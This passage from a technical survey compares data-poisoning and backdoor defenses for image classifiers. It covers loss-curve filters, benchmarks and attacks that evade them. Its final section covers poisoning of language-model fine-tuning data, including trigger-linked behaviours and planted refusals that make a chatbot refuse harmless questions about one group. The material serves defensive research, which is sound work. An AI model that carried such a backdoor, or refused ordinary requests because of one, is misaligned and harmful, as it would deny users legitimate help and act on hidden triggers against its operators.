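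In a harder test, half of the training set was poison, and the defender still isolated only 500 images, or 2% of the 25,000 poisons. Attack success fell from 100% to 5.0% for BadNets, 16.1% for Trojan, 27.3% for Blend and 25.7% for Dynamic, while clean accuracy dropped by two to five percentage points. At 70% poison, the defense still worked against BadNets, but Blend succeeded 62% of the time and Dynamic 69%. By the same calculation as before, the isolated images outweigh the remaining poisons by 2 to 1 at 50% poison and by only 1.4 to 1 at 70%.

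The method assumes that the attack targets a single label and that the poisons are among the images learned fastest. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* acknowledges that an attacker might get past the threshold by keeping the loss on the poisons high, but reports no known way to do this without control over training.

### High early loss or low early loss?

Shen and Sanghavi stopped a watermark backdoor by removing the images with the highest loss after a short training run. That couldn't have worked if the poisons had been the easiest images to learn. Several differences between the two studies might explain the conflict.

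*Anti-Backdoor Learning* notes that the 2018 study tested only simple BadNets-type attacks. The type of trigger can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was among the attacks the 2021 networks learned within two epochs.

The 2018 test used 250 poisons and the 2021 test used 5,000, so a network saw as many triggered images in two epochs at the 2021 rate as in 40 epochs at the 2018 rate. The 2021 tests also included BadNets at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on the poisons fell faster at each higher rate. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that their network learned images blended with a random pattern more slowly than clean ones at low poison rates and faster than clean ones at high rates.

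The loss on a triggered image is high until the network learns the trigger, and low afterwards. The network learns the trigger later when the poison rate is low, so in the same epoch, poisoned images can have a higher loss than clean images at a low poison rate and a lower loss at a high one.

At 10% poison, the fast drop in loss appeared both in a small network on CIFAR-10 and in a larger one on a set of ImageNet photographs. At 1%, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* still reduced the success of BadNets to 3% with its small network. Alex and colleagues trained a much larger network with a different optimizer and deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss, but their patch trigger, also at 1% poison, still worked 92% of the time. Because they deleted the low-loss images instead of training against them, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

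None of these studies repeated the 2018 test while changing one factor at a time, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed. Neither high nor low early loss is a general property of backdoors, because differences in poison rate and timing are enough to produce either one.

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues added another exception, the source-specific backdoor. Its trigger works only on images of one class, such as airplanes. To teach the network this restriction, the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes and leaves their labels correct. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the label, so the shortcut is harder to learn.

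The table lists the CIFAR-10 attacks that a network did not consistently learn faster than clean images in the two 2025 studies. Most had a poison rate of about 1% or less.

| Attack | Loss on the poisons compared with clean images | Study |
|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | Higher throughout | Alex and colleagues |
| Blended random pattern, low poison rate | Higher | Alex and colleagues |
| Small checkerboard patch | About the same | Alex and colleagues |
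| Pattern added to the image's frequencies | Higher at first, then lower | Alex and colleagues |
| Narcissus, 25 poisons | Higher until epoch 10, then lower | Alex and colleagues |
| Narcissus, 25 poisons | Higher throughout | Gao and colleagues |
| Source-specific white square | Overlapping, often higher | Gao and colleagues |

The two studies report conflicting results on Narcissus, even though both used 25 poisons. They used different networks. The first trained for 100 epochs, and the second trained for 400 with unusually small batches of four images.

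### Comparing the whole loss curve

If poisons can be learned too fast or too slowly, a filter could look for any unusual loss trajectory. BaDLoss, the method of Alex and colleagues, does this with a trusted sample of 250 clean images:

1. Add the trusted images to the training set and train for 30% of the usual number of epochs.
2. After every epoch, record the loss of every image. Skip epochs in which the average loss suddenly spikes.
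3. For each image, find the 50 trusted images with the most similar trajectories.
4. Score the image by its distance from those 50.
5. Delete the 40% of images with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

With $s_i$ as the list of losses for image $i$ and $N(i)$ as its 50 nearest trusted images, the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N(i)} \ln\big(\|s_i - s_g\|_2 + \epsilon\big)$$

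where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero.

Suppose a trusted image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 over three epochs. A quickly learned poison with losses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0 is at a distance of 1.9 from it, and a slowly learned poison with losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 1.9 is at a distance of 1.6. A clean image with losses of 1.9, 1.3 and 0.8 is at a distance of only 0.2. A low-loss filter would catch only the first poison, and a high-loss filter only the second.

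The curves take little space. For 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 15 epochs, the defender stores 18 million numbers, about 72 megabytes.

### Several attacks at once

Most defenses had been tested against one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues therefore put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of the images. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point, and the backdoors worked 81% of the time on average. On a traffic-sign dataset, a one-pixel trigger that worked 1% of the time by itself worked 93% of the time alongside other attacks.

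Several attacks used together can defeat a filter that handles each of them alone. A method that isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss may catch only poisons from the attack the model learns fastest. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups, so it fails if a class contains clean images and two kinds of poison.

| CIFAR-10, seven attacks | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Average attack success |
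|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | none | 91.8% | 81.1% |
| Deleting low-loss images | 15% | 90.7% | 63.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 15% | 90.8% | 46.4% |
| BaDLoss | 40% | 88.4% | 8.0% |

The stripe pattern, a clean-label attack, survived BaDLoss best, with a success rate of 33.5%. The average success rate is also uncertain, because a second table in the same study gives 11.4% for the same settings. Almost all of the difference comes from the blended random pattern, which succeeded 29.7% of the time in that table and 6.2% in the main results.

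Deleting 40% of the 50,000 images removed 20,000, but only about 4,000 of the 50,000 were poisons, so the filter discarded at least 16,000 clean images, more than a third of the clean data. Smaller cuts protected much less, with average attack success at 60% after deleting 20% of the images and 33% after deleting 30%. Alex and colleagues chose 40% after seeing these results, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the triggers. They then used the same setting on other datasets without further tuning. Average attack success fell from 89% to 10% on traffic signs, from 73% to 19% on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, and from 89% to 16% on the full ImageNet, where only 0.28% of the images were poisons.

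BaDLoss also deletes clean images unevenly across classes. On the traffic signs, it removed 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes and 52.5% in the smallest. Rare classes have more erratic loss curves, and a trusted sample of 250 images contains few examples of them. Choosing a fixed number of trusted images from each class might help, but the study did not test this.

An attacker could evade BaDLoss by matching the loss curve of clean images. The checkerboard patch happened to come fairly close, but the filter still removed enough of the patched images to cut the attack's success rate to 1.7%. Alex and colleagues think deliberate matching would take too much computation, because the attacker would have to train the network many times while adjusting the trigger. They also mention that an attacker could use less computation by choosing a poison rate at which the network learns the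 trigger about as fast as everything else.

### Loss curves after training has settled

Telltale, a filter by Gao and colleagues, also uses loss curves but ignores the early epochs. They found that the relative difference between poisons and clean images was larger once training had converged. After the validation loss stops changing, the model trains for some more epochs, and the filter uses only the losses from those. In a 120-epoch run with BadNets, it used epochs 93 to 120.

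A small neural network compresses each of these late curves, and a Fourier transform splits the result into waves of different frequencies. The filter keeps each wave's size and position. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then separates poisons from clean images. It doesn't need a trusted sample or the poison rate, and it can return a single group if the dataset is clean.

In tests with four dirty-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, Telltale caught between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisons and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean images. For the source-specific backdoor, it caught 97.4% of the poisons and flagged 0.31% of the clean images. It also caught 24 of the 25 Narcissus poisons, but flagged 0.61% of the clean images, about 305, so only roughly 7% of the flagged images were poisons. On a dataset without any poison, it flagged 1.24% of the images.

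Including the early epochs made Telltale's detection worse. With the full curve, it caught 84% of the Narcissus poisons and flagged 4.3% of the clean images. In a test with an ordinary backdoor and no Fourier step, it caught only 83% of the poisons and flagged 40% of the clean images. That comparison may exaggerate the value of the Fourier step, because the transform also changes the scale of the distances, and the tests used a fixed clustering radius.

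Most of the poisons it missed seem to have been harmless. With WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, it missed 67 of 2,500 poisons, and the network didn't give the attacker's label to 40 of those. Even 500 poisons were too few for a strong WaNet attack in these experiments.

The filter isn't limited to classifiers, because every kind of model has a loss. Gao and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, after adding a white square to 1% of the photographs and changing their age labels to 50. Telltale flagged all of the poisoned photographs and 0.04% of the clean ones. It needs a complete training run before it can start filtering.

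### Learning the backdoor on purpose

Other methods use the loss to split a dataset into a clean part and a poisoned part, then refine the split as training continues. One of them is ASD, from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), which needs some trusted clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that a defender should build a model that recognises the poison instead of one that recognises the clean data, since the poison is easier to learn. Their method, HARVEY, needs no trusted sample:

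1. Train on everything for 20 epochs and mark the half with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Start a new network and train it on the suspects. Then train it against the other half for one epoch, so that it forgets how to classify clean images.
3. Use this network to split the whole dataset again. Train it further on the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss, and repeat. The split becomes stable after about ten rounds.
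4. Use the network from the first round to pick out clean images that the final split has wrongly marked as suspect. Most of them belong to the class under attack.
5. Delete the remaining suspects and train a normal network on the rest.

The usual loss, $-\log p_y$, has no upper limit, so it is hard to choose a threshold. HARVEY instead uses the reverse cross-entropy

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1-p_y)$$

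where $C$ is a constant and $p_y$ is the probability of the example's label. The threshold is $C/2$, which simply means that an image is suspect if the network gives its label a probability above one half. Both losses rank images in the same order, because both depend only on $p_y$. Zhao and Wressnegger report that clean accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 points when they used the ordinary loss instead, but they set its threshold at 5. That marks every image whose label has a probability above 0.7% as suspect, so the comparison probably says more about the threshold than the loss.

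HARVEY reduced average attack success from nearly 100% to 0.85% across six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. Clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defense. On average, HARVEY caught 99.7% of the poisons, and 66% of the images it removed were poisons. With 5,000 poisons, it would miss about 15 and delete about 2,600 clean images. The whole process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

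The main tests used a 10% poison rate for every attack except a clean-label one, for which half of the target class was poison. Early loss is most informative under these conditions. With 25 Narcissus poisons or a one-pixel trigger, the poisons might start in the high-loss half. HARVEY would then train against them along with the clean images and keep them for the final training run.

### Keeping the images that stay uncertain

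In 2026, the same researchers, Zhao and Wressnegger, stopped trying to separate the two groups precisely. Their method in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* tries to find a coreset with very little poison in it. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that is nearly as useful for training as the whole. To choose it, the method measures how uncertain the network is about each image over many epochs.

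Entropy is a standard measure of this uncertainty. If a network with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the entropy of its prediction is 0.08. If it gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. Over 20 epochs at these values, the totals would be about 1.6 and 13.5. An image that the network classifies with high confidence from the start therefore has a lower total than one that reaches the same confidence later.

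After a few warm-up epochs, the method trains on all the data in each epoch, makes the network partly unlearn the images with the highest entropy totals, and then adds each image's new entropy to its total. This unlearning keeps the network uncertain about clean images, much as the loss threshold did in 2021. At the end, the defender trains on the images with the highest totals, either a fixed 40% or 50% of the dataset or a share set by an adaptive cut-off.

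Removing the points learned earliest also discards many clean images, but mainly easy ones. A network can learn well without many of these, judging by the forgetting counts of Toneva and colleagues.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with earlier defenses on eight CIFAR-10 attacks. They counted a defense as failing if the attack success rate was 50% or more, or if accuracy fell by at least five points. This standard is loose, because a defense could pass even if the backdoor still worked 40% of the time. HARVEY failed only against Adaptive-Blend, an attack of the kind Qi and colleagues designed, in which some images with the trigger keep their correct labels. The method from 2021 failed against both Adaptive-Blend and WaNet. The coreset method did not fail against any of the eight attacks.

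## Side-by-side tests of filters, 2021–2026

Zhao and Wressnegger chose the settings in which they tested their coreset method, and most results so far come from tests like this. A benchmark instead runs many attacks and defenses on the same data and networks and scores them the same way. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues found that few studies had done this for poisoning.

### Attacks under equal conditions

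*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks without any filter. Its results matter for judging filters because any filter looks effective against an attack that would have failed anyway.

They first repeated four attacks in settings close to the original ones, with 100 trials each. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, convex polytope 88%, Turner's clean-label backdoor 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69%. Success rates fell when they changed the settings. With a more common training recipe, which includes randomly flipping and cropping the images, feature collision succeeded 51% of the time and convex polytope 19%. When the victim used a ResNet-18, the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 18% of the time. Mirroring the target photograph cut feature collision's success rate to 7%.

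The benchmark compared six attacks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with randomly chosen classes and pixel changes of at most 8 steps out of 255. In one scenario, the defender took a network trained on other, clean data and retrained only its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the defender trained from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

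| Attack | Last layer, network known to the attacker | Last layer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Turner's clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

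Five of the six attacks almost never worked against models trained from scratch, so a filter that removed nothing would have seemed to stop them. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch, and gradient matching 32%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poison rate at 1%. Attack success rates changed with no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope succeeded more often depended on the dataset size. Two tests that both use 1% poison may therefore not be equally hard.

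### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested 8 backdoor attacks against 9 defenses on four image datasets, with five networks and five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. This made 8,000 combinations, including runs without a defense. Three of the defenses were activation clustering, spectral signatures and the method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Many of the others repair a trained model instead of filtering its data. The extended edition (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses, with 11,492 combinations.

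Both editions report clean accuracy, attack success and the share of triggered images that get their correct label. The 2024 edition also combines the first two into a defense effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the drop in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 40% without losing accuracy scores 0.8, even though the backdoor still often works. If the attack succeeded only 10% of the time before the defense, even a perfect defense would score 0.55.

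By this measure, most defenses easily removed BadNets, a simple patch trigger. The Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, resisted most of them on all four datasets, although it dates from 2017. Scores were much lower on TinyImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

Attack success mostly rose with the poison rate under activation clustering and spectral signatures, probably because more poisoned points got past the filter. But it sometimes fell sharply at the highest poison rate under Anti-Backdoor Learning.

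Wu and colleagues also varied the poison rate and trigger strength while training a network on CIFAR-10. The loss on poisons generally fell faster when either was higher. BadNets was the exception. The network learned its poisons more slowly than the clean images but still learned a working backdoor. The researchers suspect that random changes to the images during training disrupt the small patch BadNets uses as a trigger. For the Blended attack, the network forgot poisons less often than clean images only when the poison rate and trigger strength were both high enough. The average poison gradient was longer than the average clean one at every poison rate tested, especially in early epochs.

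### One filter, two opposite results

In the 2021 tests, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the attack success rate of Turner's clean-label backdoor to 0.0% with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested the method against the same attack at two poison rates and counted how many of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned.

| Poison rate | Poisons among the 500 isolated images | Clean images |
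|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 500 |

At a 5% poison rate, the method's last stage trained the network against 500 clean images, so it could not remove the backdoor. The attack, dataset and method stayed the same, so the poison rate explains the difference. Wu and colleagues found that the gap in early loss between poisons and clean images was larger at the higher rate.

The result at 10% is also less impressive than it looks. Turner's attack alters only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. At a 10% poison rate, every image in the target class is poisoned, so a filter that picks the right class can't remove a clean image by mistake. At 5%, half of the class is clean, and the filter has to separate the clean images from the poisoned ones.

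### How well people and programs pick out clean data

Several filters need a trusted sample. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a defender could extract one from the suspect data. They first showed how pure the sample has to be. A detector that looks for unusual image frequencies caught 99.95% of BadNets poisons with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

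Zeng and colleagues then tested five automated methods on CIFAR-10, using each to rank the images by suspicion and keeping the 100 least suspicious from every class. The table gives the percentage of clean images among the 100 kept from the attacked class for four of the methods.

| Attack | Random choice | Distance from class average, in pixels | Spectral signatures | Early loss | Influence on own loss |
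|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of one class changed to another | 83.3 | 92 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| BadNets | 66.7 | 63 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Feature collision | 90 | 90 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Narcissus | 90 | 90 | 94.0 | 82.0 | 88.3 |

Each method did worse than random choice on at least one attack. The fifth method measured each image's distance from a typical image reconstructed from the trained network. Against the Narcissus attack, all 100 images it chose were poisons.

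The early-loss method flags images with low loss as suspicious, so it keeps the images that a network learns slowly. This backfires when the attacker assigns random wrong labels. In a test where 20% of the images had such labels, about 90% of the images the method kept were mislabelled.

For the human test, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one set per attack, with 100 poisoned images in each, and gave each set to three inspectors.

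| What the attacker changed | Poisons that inspectors missed |
|---|---|
| Only the labels | 8.3% |
| Labels and images | 10.8% |
| Only the images | over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. Random flagging at that rate would have missed about 91% of the poisons, so the inspectors did only slightly better than chance when the labels were correct. The images were tiny, and people might notice more in larger photographs.

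Zeng and colleagues then proposed their own method, Meta-Sift. It divides the data so that a model trained on one part, $B$, does as badly as possible on the rest:

$$\max_{B}\;\sum_{z\,\notin\, B}\ell\big(\theta^*(B);z\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}\ell(\theta;z)$$

The subset $B$ must contain at least half of the data. If $B$ is clean, the poisons outside it should have a high loss, because their labels or images don't fit what the model has learned. Trying every possible subset is impossible, so a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these weights along with the model. Meta-Sift repeats this five times with randomly altered copies of the images, averages the weights and keeps the examples with the highest weights in each class.

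In tests with 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift kept never included a poison. It took about 500 seconds, compared with more than 5,400 for methods that need a fully trained network. But 1,000 images are only 2% of the training set. On traffic signs, the selection stayed clean up to about 4,000 images when the attacker changed labels, and was still highly precise at about 2,000 against Narcissus. Meta-Sift is therefore better at finding a trusted sample than at cleaning a whole dataset.

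### When nearly all the data is poisoned

The benchmark APBench covers availability attacks, which slightly alter training images so that a model learns little of use from them. They have the same aim as indiscriminate attacks, but *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) treats them as a separate type because existing availability attacks usually need to alter 100% of the data.

They weaken quickly when some of the data is clean. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) measured the accuracy of networks trained on partly poisoned CIFAR-10 images:

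| Share poisoned | Accuracy under three attacks |
|---|---|
| 95% | 75.6%, 82.1%, 84.2% |
| 90% | 82.2%, 86.6%, 89.2% |
| 80% | 87.6%, 89.8%, 91.2% |

When an availability attack poisons the whole dataset, a filter has no clean points to keep, and leaving 20% of the data clean removes much of the harm even without a filter. A ranking of defenses against these attacks therefore doesn't show how well filters handle a small share of poison.

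### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and tested 16 defenses. They used five attacks, three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet), four networks and poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus unpoisoned data. The roughly 2,800 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing.

On MNIST and CIFAR-100, two methods that don't filter, NAD and PDB, best combined high accuracy with low attack success. NAD repairs a trained model, while PDB plants its own harmless backdoor during training. Spectral signatures often preserved accuracy but did not reduce attack success. On ImageNet, Meta-Sift kept attack success to at most 1% with accuracy between about 66% and 80%, while every other defense either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

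Meta-Sift kept attack success low against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell below 10%. Zeng and colleagues had measured the purity of a small selected subset, while Abad and colleagues evaluated the final model. Even a perfectly clean subset can be too small to train on. For example, 1,000 images would be only ten per class on CIFAR-100.

*RPP* (2026) proposes a new filter and compares it with existing filters on ten attacks. For six of the existing filters, the table gives the percentage of poisons caught, followed by the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged, on a dataset with balanced classes.

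| Filter | BadNets | WaNet | Sleeper Agent | Adaptive-Blend | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 / 5.6 | 59.6 / 8.8 | 61.3 / 5.1 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 12.1 / 8.5 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 45.6 / 17.9 | 88.0 / 9.3 | 9.3 / 26.7 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4 / 3.9 | 78.6 / 8.2 | 20.3 / 1.7 | 50.2 / 3.9 | 1.8 / 2.8 |
| CT | 93.9 / 8.7 | 92.6 / 9.5 | 82.1 / 11.2 | 86.7 / 6.5 | 22.1 / 17.5 |
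| ASSET | 89.9 / 17.8 | 93.0 / 11.7 | 52.9 / 15.4 | 80.3 / 10.6 | 92.1 / 4.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0 / 19.3 | 84.2 / 19.9 | 45.1 / 8.5 | 79.9 / 22.4 | 67.3 / 19.5 |

CT checks how stable a prediction is when the model changes, ASSET uses training loss, and SCALE-UP checks how predictions change when pixel values increase. Each of the six filters did poorly against at least one attack. CT had the best overall record on the first four attacks but missed nearly 80% of the Narcissus poisons. ASSET caught 92% of the Narcissus poisons but only about half of the Sleeper Agent poisons. Against Narcissus, activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisons.

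Spectral signatures and activation clustering detect Adaptive-Blend at surprisingly high rates, given that Qi and colleagues designed this kind of attack to defeat them.

*SCR* (2026) compares a new detector with eight existing ones on three datasets, using eight dirty-label and four clean-label attacks and averaging ten runs. Each detector gets the same 30 clean images per class, except SPECTRE and one other, which need none. *SCR* also reports clean-label poison rates as a share of both the whole training set and the target class, which avoids the confusion over 5% and 10% described above.

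### Why the rankings disagree

Changing the poison rate can reverse a filter's result, as it did for Anti-Backdoor Learning. The rate matters even more for filters that need to know it, because a benchmark that supplies the true rate will rank them higher than a benchmark that uses a fixed guess.

Wu and colleagues found that some defenses did well only under specific settings. If researchers tune a new filter on the attacks used in a test but leave older filters at their default settings, the new filter will probably do better.

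Studies also measure different outcomes. In the *RPP* tests, spectral signatures caught 93% of BadNets poisons and 92% of Blended ones, while Abad and colleagues found that the method did not lower attack success. Both results can be true, because a filter that catches 93% of 10,000 poisons leaves 700, and some backdoors need far fewer to work.

Of the six filters, SCALE-UP catches the most BadNets poisons, but it also flags 19.3% of the clean images. Activation clustering catches nearly as many poisons and flags 2.8% of the clean images. On a dataset with many rare cases, the difference in clean images flagged could matter more than the extra two percentage points of poisons that SCALE-UP catches.

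A filter's results can also depend on the attack. In tests by Peri and colleagues, Deep k-NN caught almost all feature-collision poisons. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) tested the same filter on backdoors at poison rates of 5% to 15%. Nearly everything the filter flagged was poison, but it typically found only 75% to 80% of the poisons.

Test results also depend on the network. In the first edition of BackdoorBench, several attacks did not reliably plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, so even a useless filter would have appeared to work against them on that network.

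Few rankings show how filters perform against an attacker who knows which filter is in use. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the proposed defenses came with a test against such an attacker. The most common attacks in the papers were BadNets and Blended, neither of which was designed to evade a filter. Several filters that had stopped older attacks failed against attacks aimed at them, such as the 2018 attacks on linear classifiers.

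### Which signal worked against which attack

For each signal, the table gives one kind of attack that it handled well and one that it handled badly. Most of the successes come from the paper that proposed the filter and apply only to the settings tested there.

| Signal | Worked against | Did badly against |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbours in the raw data, with a trusted sample | Optimized indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers (Paudice and colleagues, 2018) | Tight clusters of poisons, without a trusted sample (Koh and colleagues, 2018) |
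| Distance from class centroids | Small amounts of poison in simple digit images (Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017) | Text with many word features (Koh and colleagues, 2018) |
| High loss, with repeated refitting | Extreme target values in regression (Jagielski and colleagues, 2018) | Stealthy regression attacks (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) |
| Shared gradient direction | Indiscriminate attacks on a spam classifier (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019) | Stealthy regression attacks at high poison rates (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2026) |
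| Outliers or clusters in feature space | BadNets (*RPP*, 2026) | Narcissus (*RPP*, 2026) |
| Labels of neighbours in feature space | Feature collision (Peri and colleagues, 2019) | A fifth to a quarter of backdoor poisons (*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, 2025) |
| Low early loss | Dirty-label backdoors at 10% poison (*Anti-Backdoor Learning*, 2021) | Turner's clean-label backdoor at 5% poison (Wu and colleagues, 2024) |
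| Isolated gradients | Gradient matching (Yang and colleagues, 2022) | Sleeper Agent, in part (Yang and colleagues, 2022) |
| Change in prediction after smoothing | Turner's clean-label backdoor (Zhao and Lao, 2023) | A faint wave pattern on traffic signs (Zhao and Lao, 2023) |
| Unusual loss curve | Seven backdoors at once (Alex and colleagues, 2025) | Faint stripes with correct labels, in part (Alex and colleagues, 2025) |
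| Human inspection | Changed labels (Zeng and colleagues, 2022) | Altered images with correct labels (Zeng and colleagues, 2022) |

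## Fine-tuning data for language models, 2023–2026

Most of the benchmarks above tested image classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. A chatbot writes free text. Its developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, often a few thousand, that show the behaviour they want. Writing these examples by hand is expensive, so developers also collect them from the public. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways of doing this. Contributors can submit finished conversations, or a company can train on the conversations people have with its chatbot. Either way, a stranger can put examples into the training set, as the spammers of 2008 could.

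### What a training point is

In fine-tuning, a training point is a prompt $x$ together with its answer $y$. The model writes the answer one token at a time. If training counts only the answer, the loss is the average over its $T$ tokens:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A network trained from random weights has a high loss on every example at first. A language model is already pretrained when fine-tuning begins, so some poisons may have a low loss from the start. Suppose an attacker pairs a harmless question with a ten-token refusal. The model would normally answer the question, so it gives the refusal's first token a probability of only 0.05. The other nine tokens complete a familiar phrase, and each gets 0.9. The refusal's average loss is 0.39. A correct ten-token answer whose tokens each get 0.5 has an average loss of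 0.69, so a high-loss filter would delete the correct answer before the poison.

The harm is also harder to define. The label "speed limit" on a picture of a stop sign is wrong, but an answer that praises a politician is an opinion, and a polite refusal is sometimes correct. Fine-tuning sets often include refusals to teach the model to turn down dangerous requests, and a filter that deleted every refusal would delete those too.

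Centroid and feature filters are hard to apply to fine-tuning data because they compare each training point with others of the same class. A fine-tuning set may hold translations, recipes and computer code, with no labels to group them by. A defender can treat the whole set as one class, but its very large natural variation makes poisons harder to detect with spectral signatures.

### Deleting the examples with the highest loss

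*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* tested the simplest loss filter on fine-tuning data in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and offensive-language datasets. Over five of the datasets they spread 100 dirty-label poisons, which were negative texts that mentioned a chosen name and were labeled positive. After ten epochs, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning the name across 13 datasets it had not trained on.

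The researchers expected these poisons to have a high loss, because their labels were wrong and because the attack favoured texts that a similar model scored as strongly negative. Deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two epochs removed half of the poisons. That meant deleting roughly 315 examples from a set of about 5,000 to remove 50 poisons. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of the texts containing the name, and its accuracy on ordinary validation examples fell by 3.0 points.

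Training for fewer epochs gave similar protection without a filter. The model learned its ordinary tasks faster than the poison. When the researchers stopped after two epochs, it misclassified only 21.4% of the texts with the name, but its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Training for the full ten epochs with steps a tenth of the size reduced misclassification of those texts to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0 points.

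The filter also depended heavily on when the defender measured the loss.

| Epochs of training before scoring | Share of the data to delete to remove half of the poisons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the filter was slightly worse than chance, since deleting a random 50% of the data would remove half of the poisons. The researchers could compare the three settings because they knew which examples were poisons, but a defender would not know this and would have to guess when to filter.

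Even after two epochs, the filter can fail. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, ran the same filter after two epochs on their own poisons and got AUROCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. An AUROC of 0, where 0.5 is chance, means that every poison had a lower loss than every clean example, so the filter would have deleted all the clean data before reaching any poison. Their poisons tie a trigger to a fixed answer or behaviour, and the models had already learned to follow instructions, which may explain why the models fitted the poisons so quickly. The two studies used different models, tasks and triggers, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

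In two of the three cases, a filter that deleted the examples with the *lowest* loss would have separated the groups perfectly. On the 2023 data, the same filter would have kept most of the poisons. In image classifiers, too, some poisons had high early loss and others had low early loss. In both settings, the defender can't tell in advance whether to delete the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

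### Poisons that are refusals

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, studied an attack that censors or discriminates by teaching a chatbot to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people while still answering everything else. In one test, poisoning 1% of the training data made a medical chatbot refuse 23% of the questions from patients of one ethnic group.

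One experiment tested the high-loss filter on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, after Llama-7B had been fine-tuned for six epochs. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, while deleting half at random would have removed about 50%.

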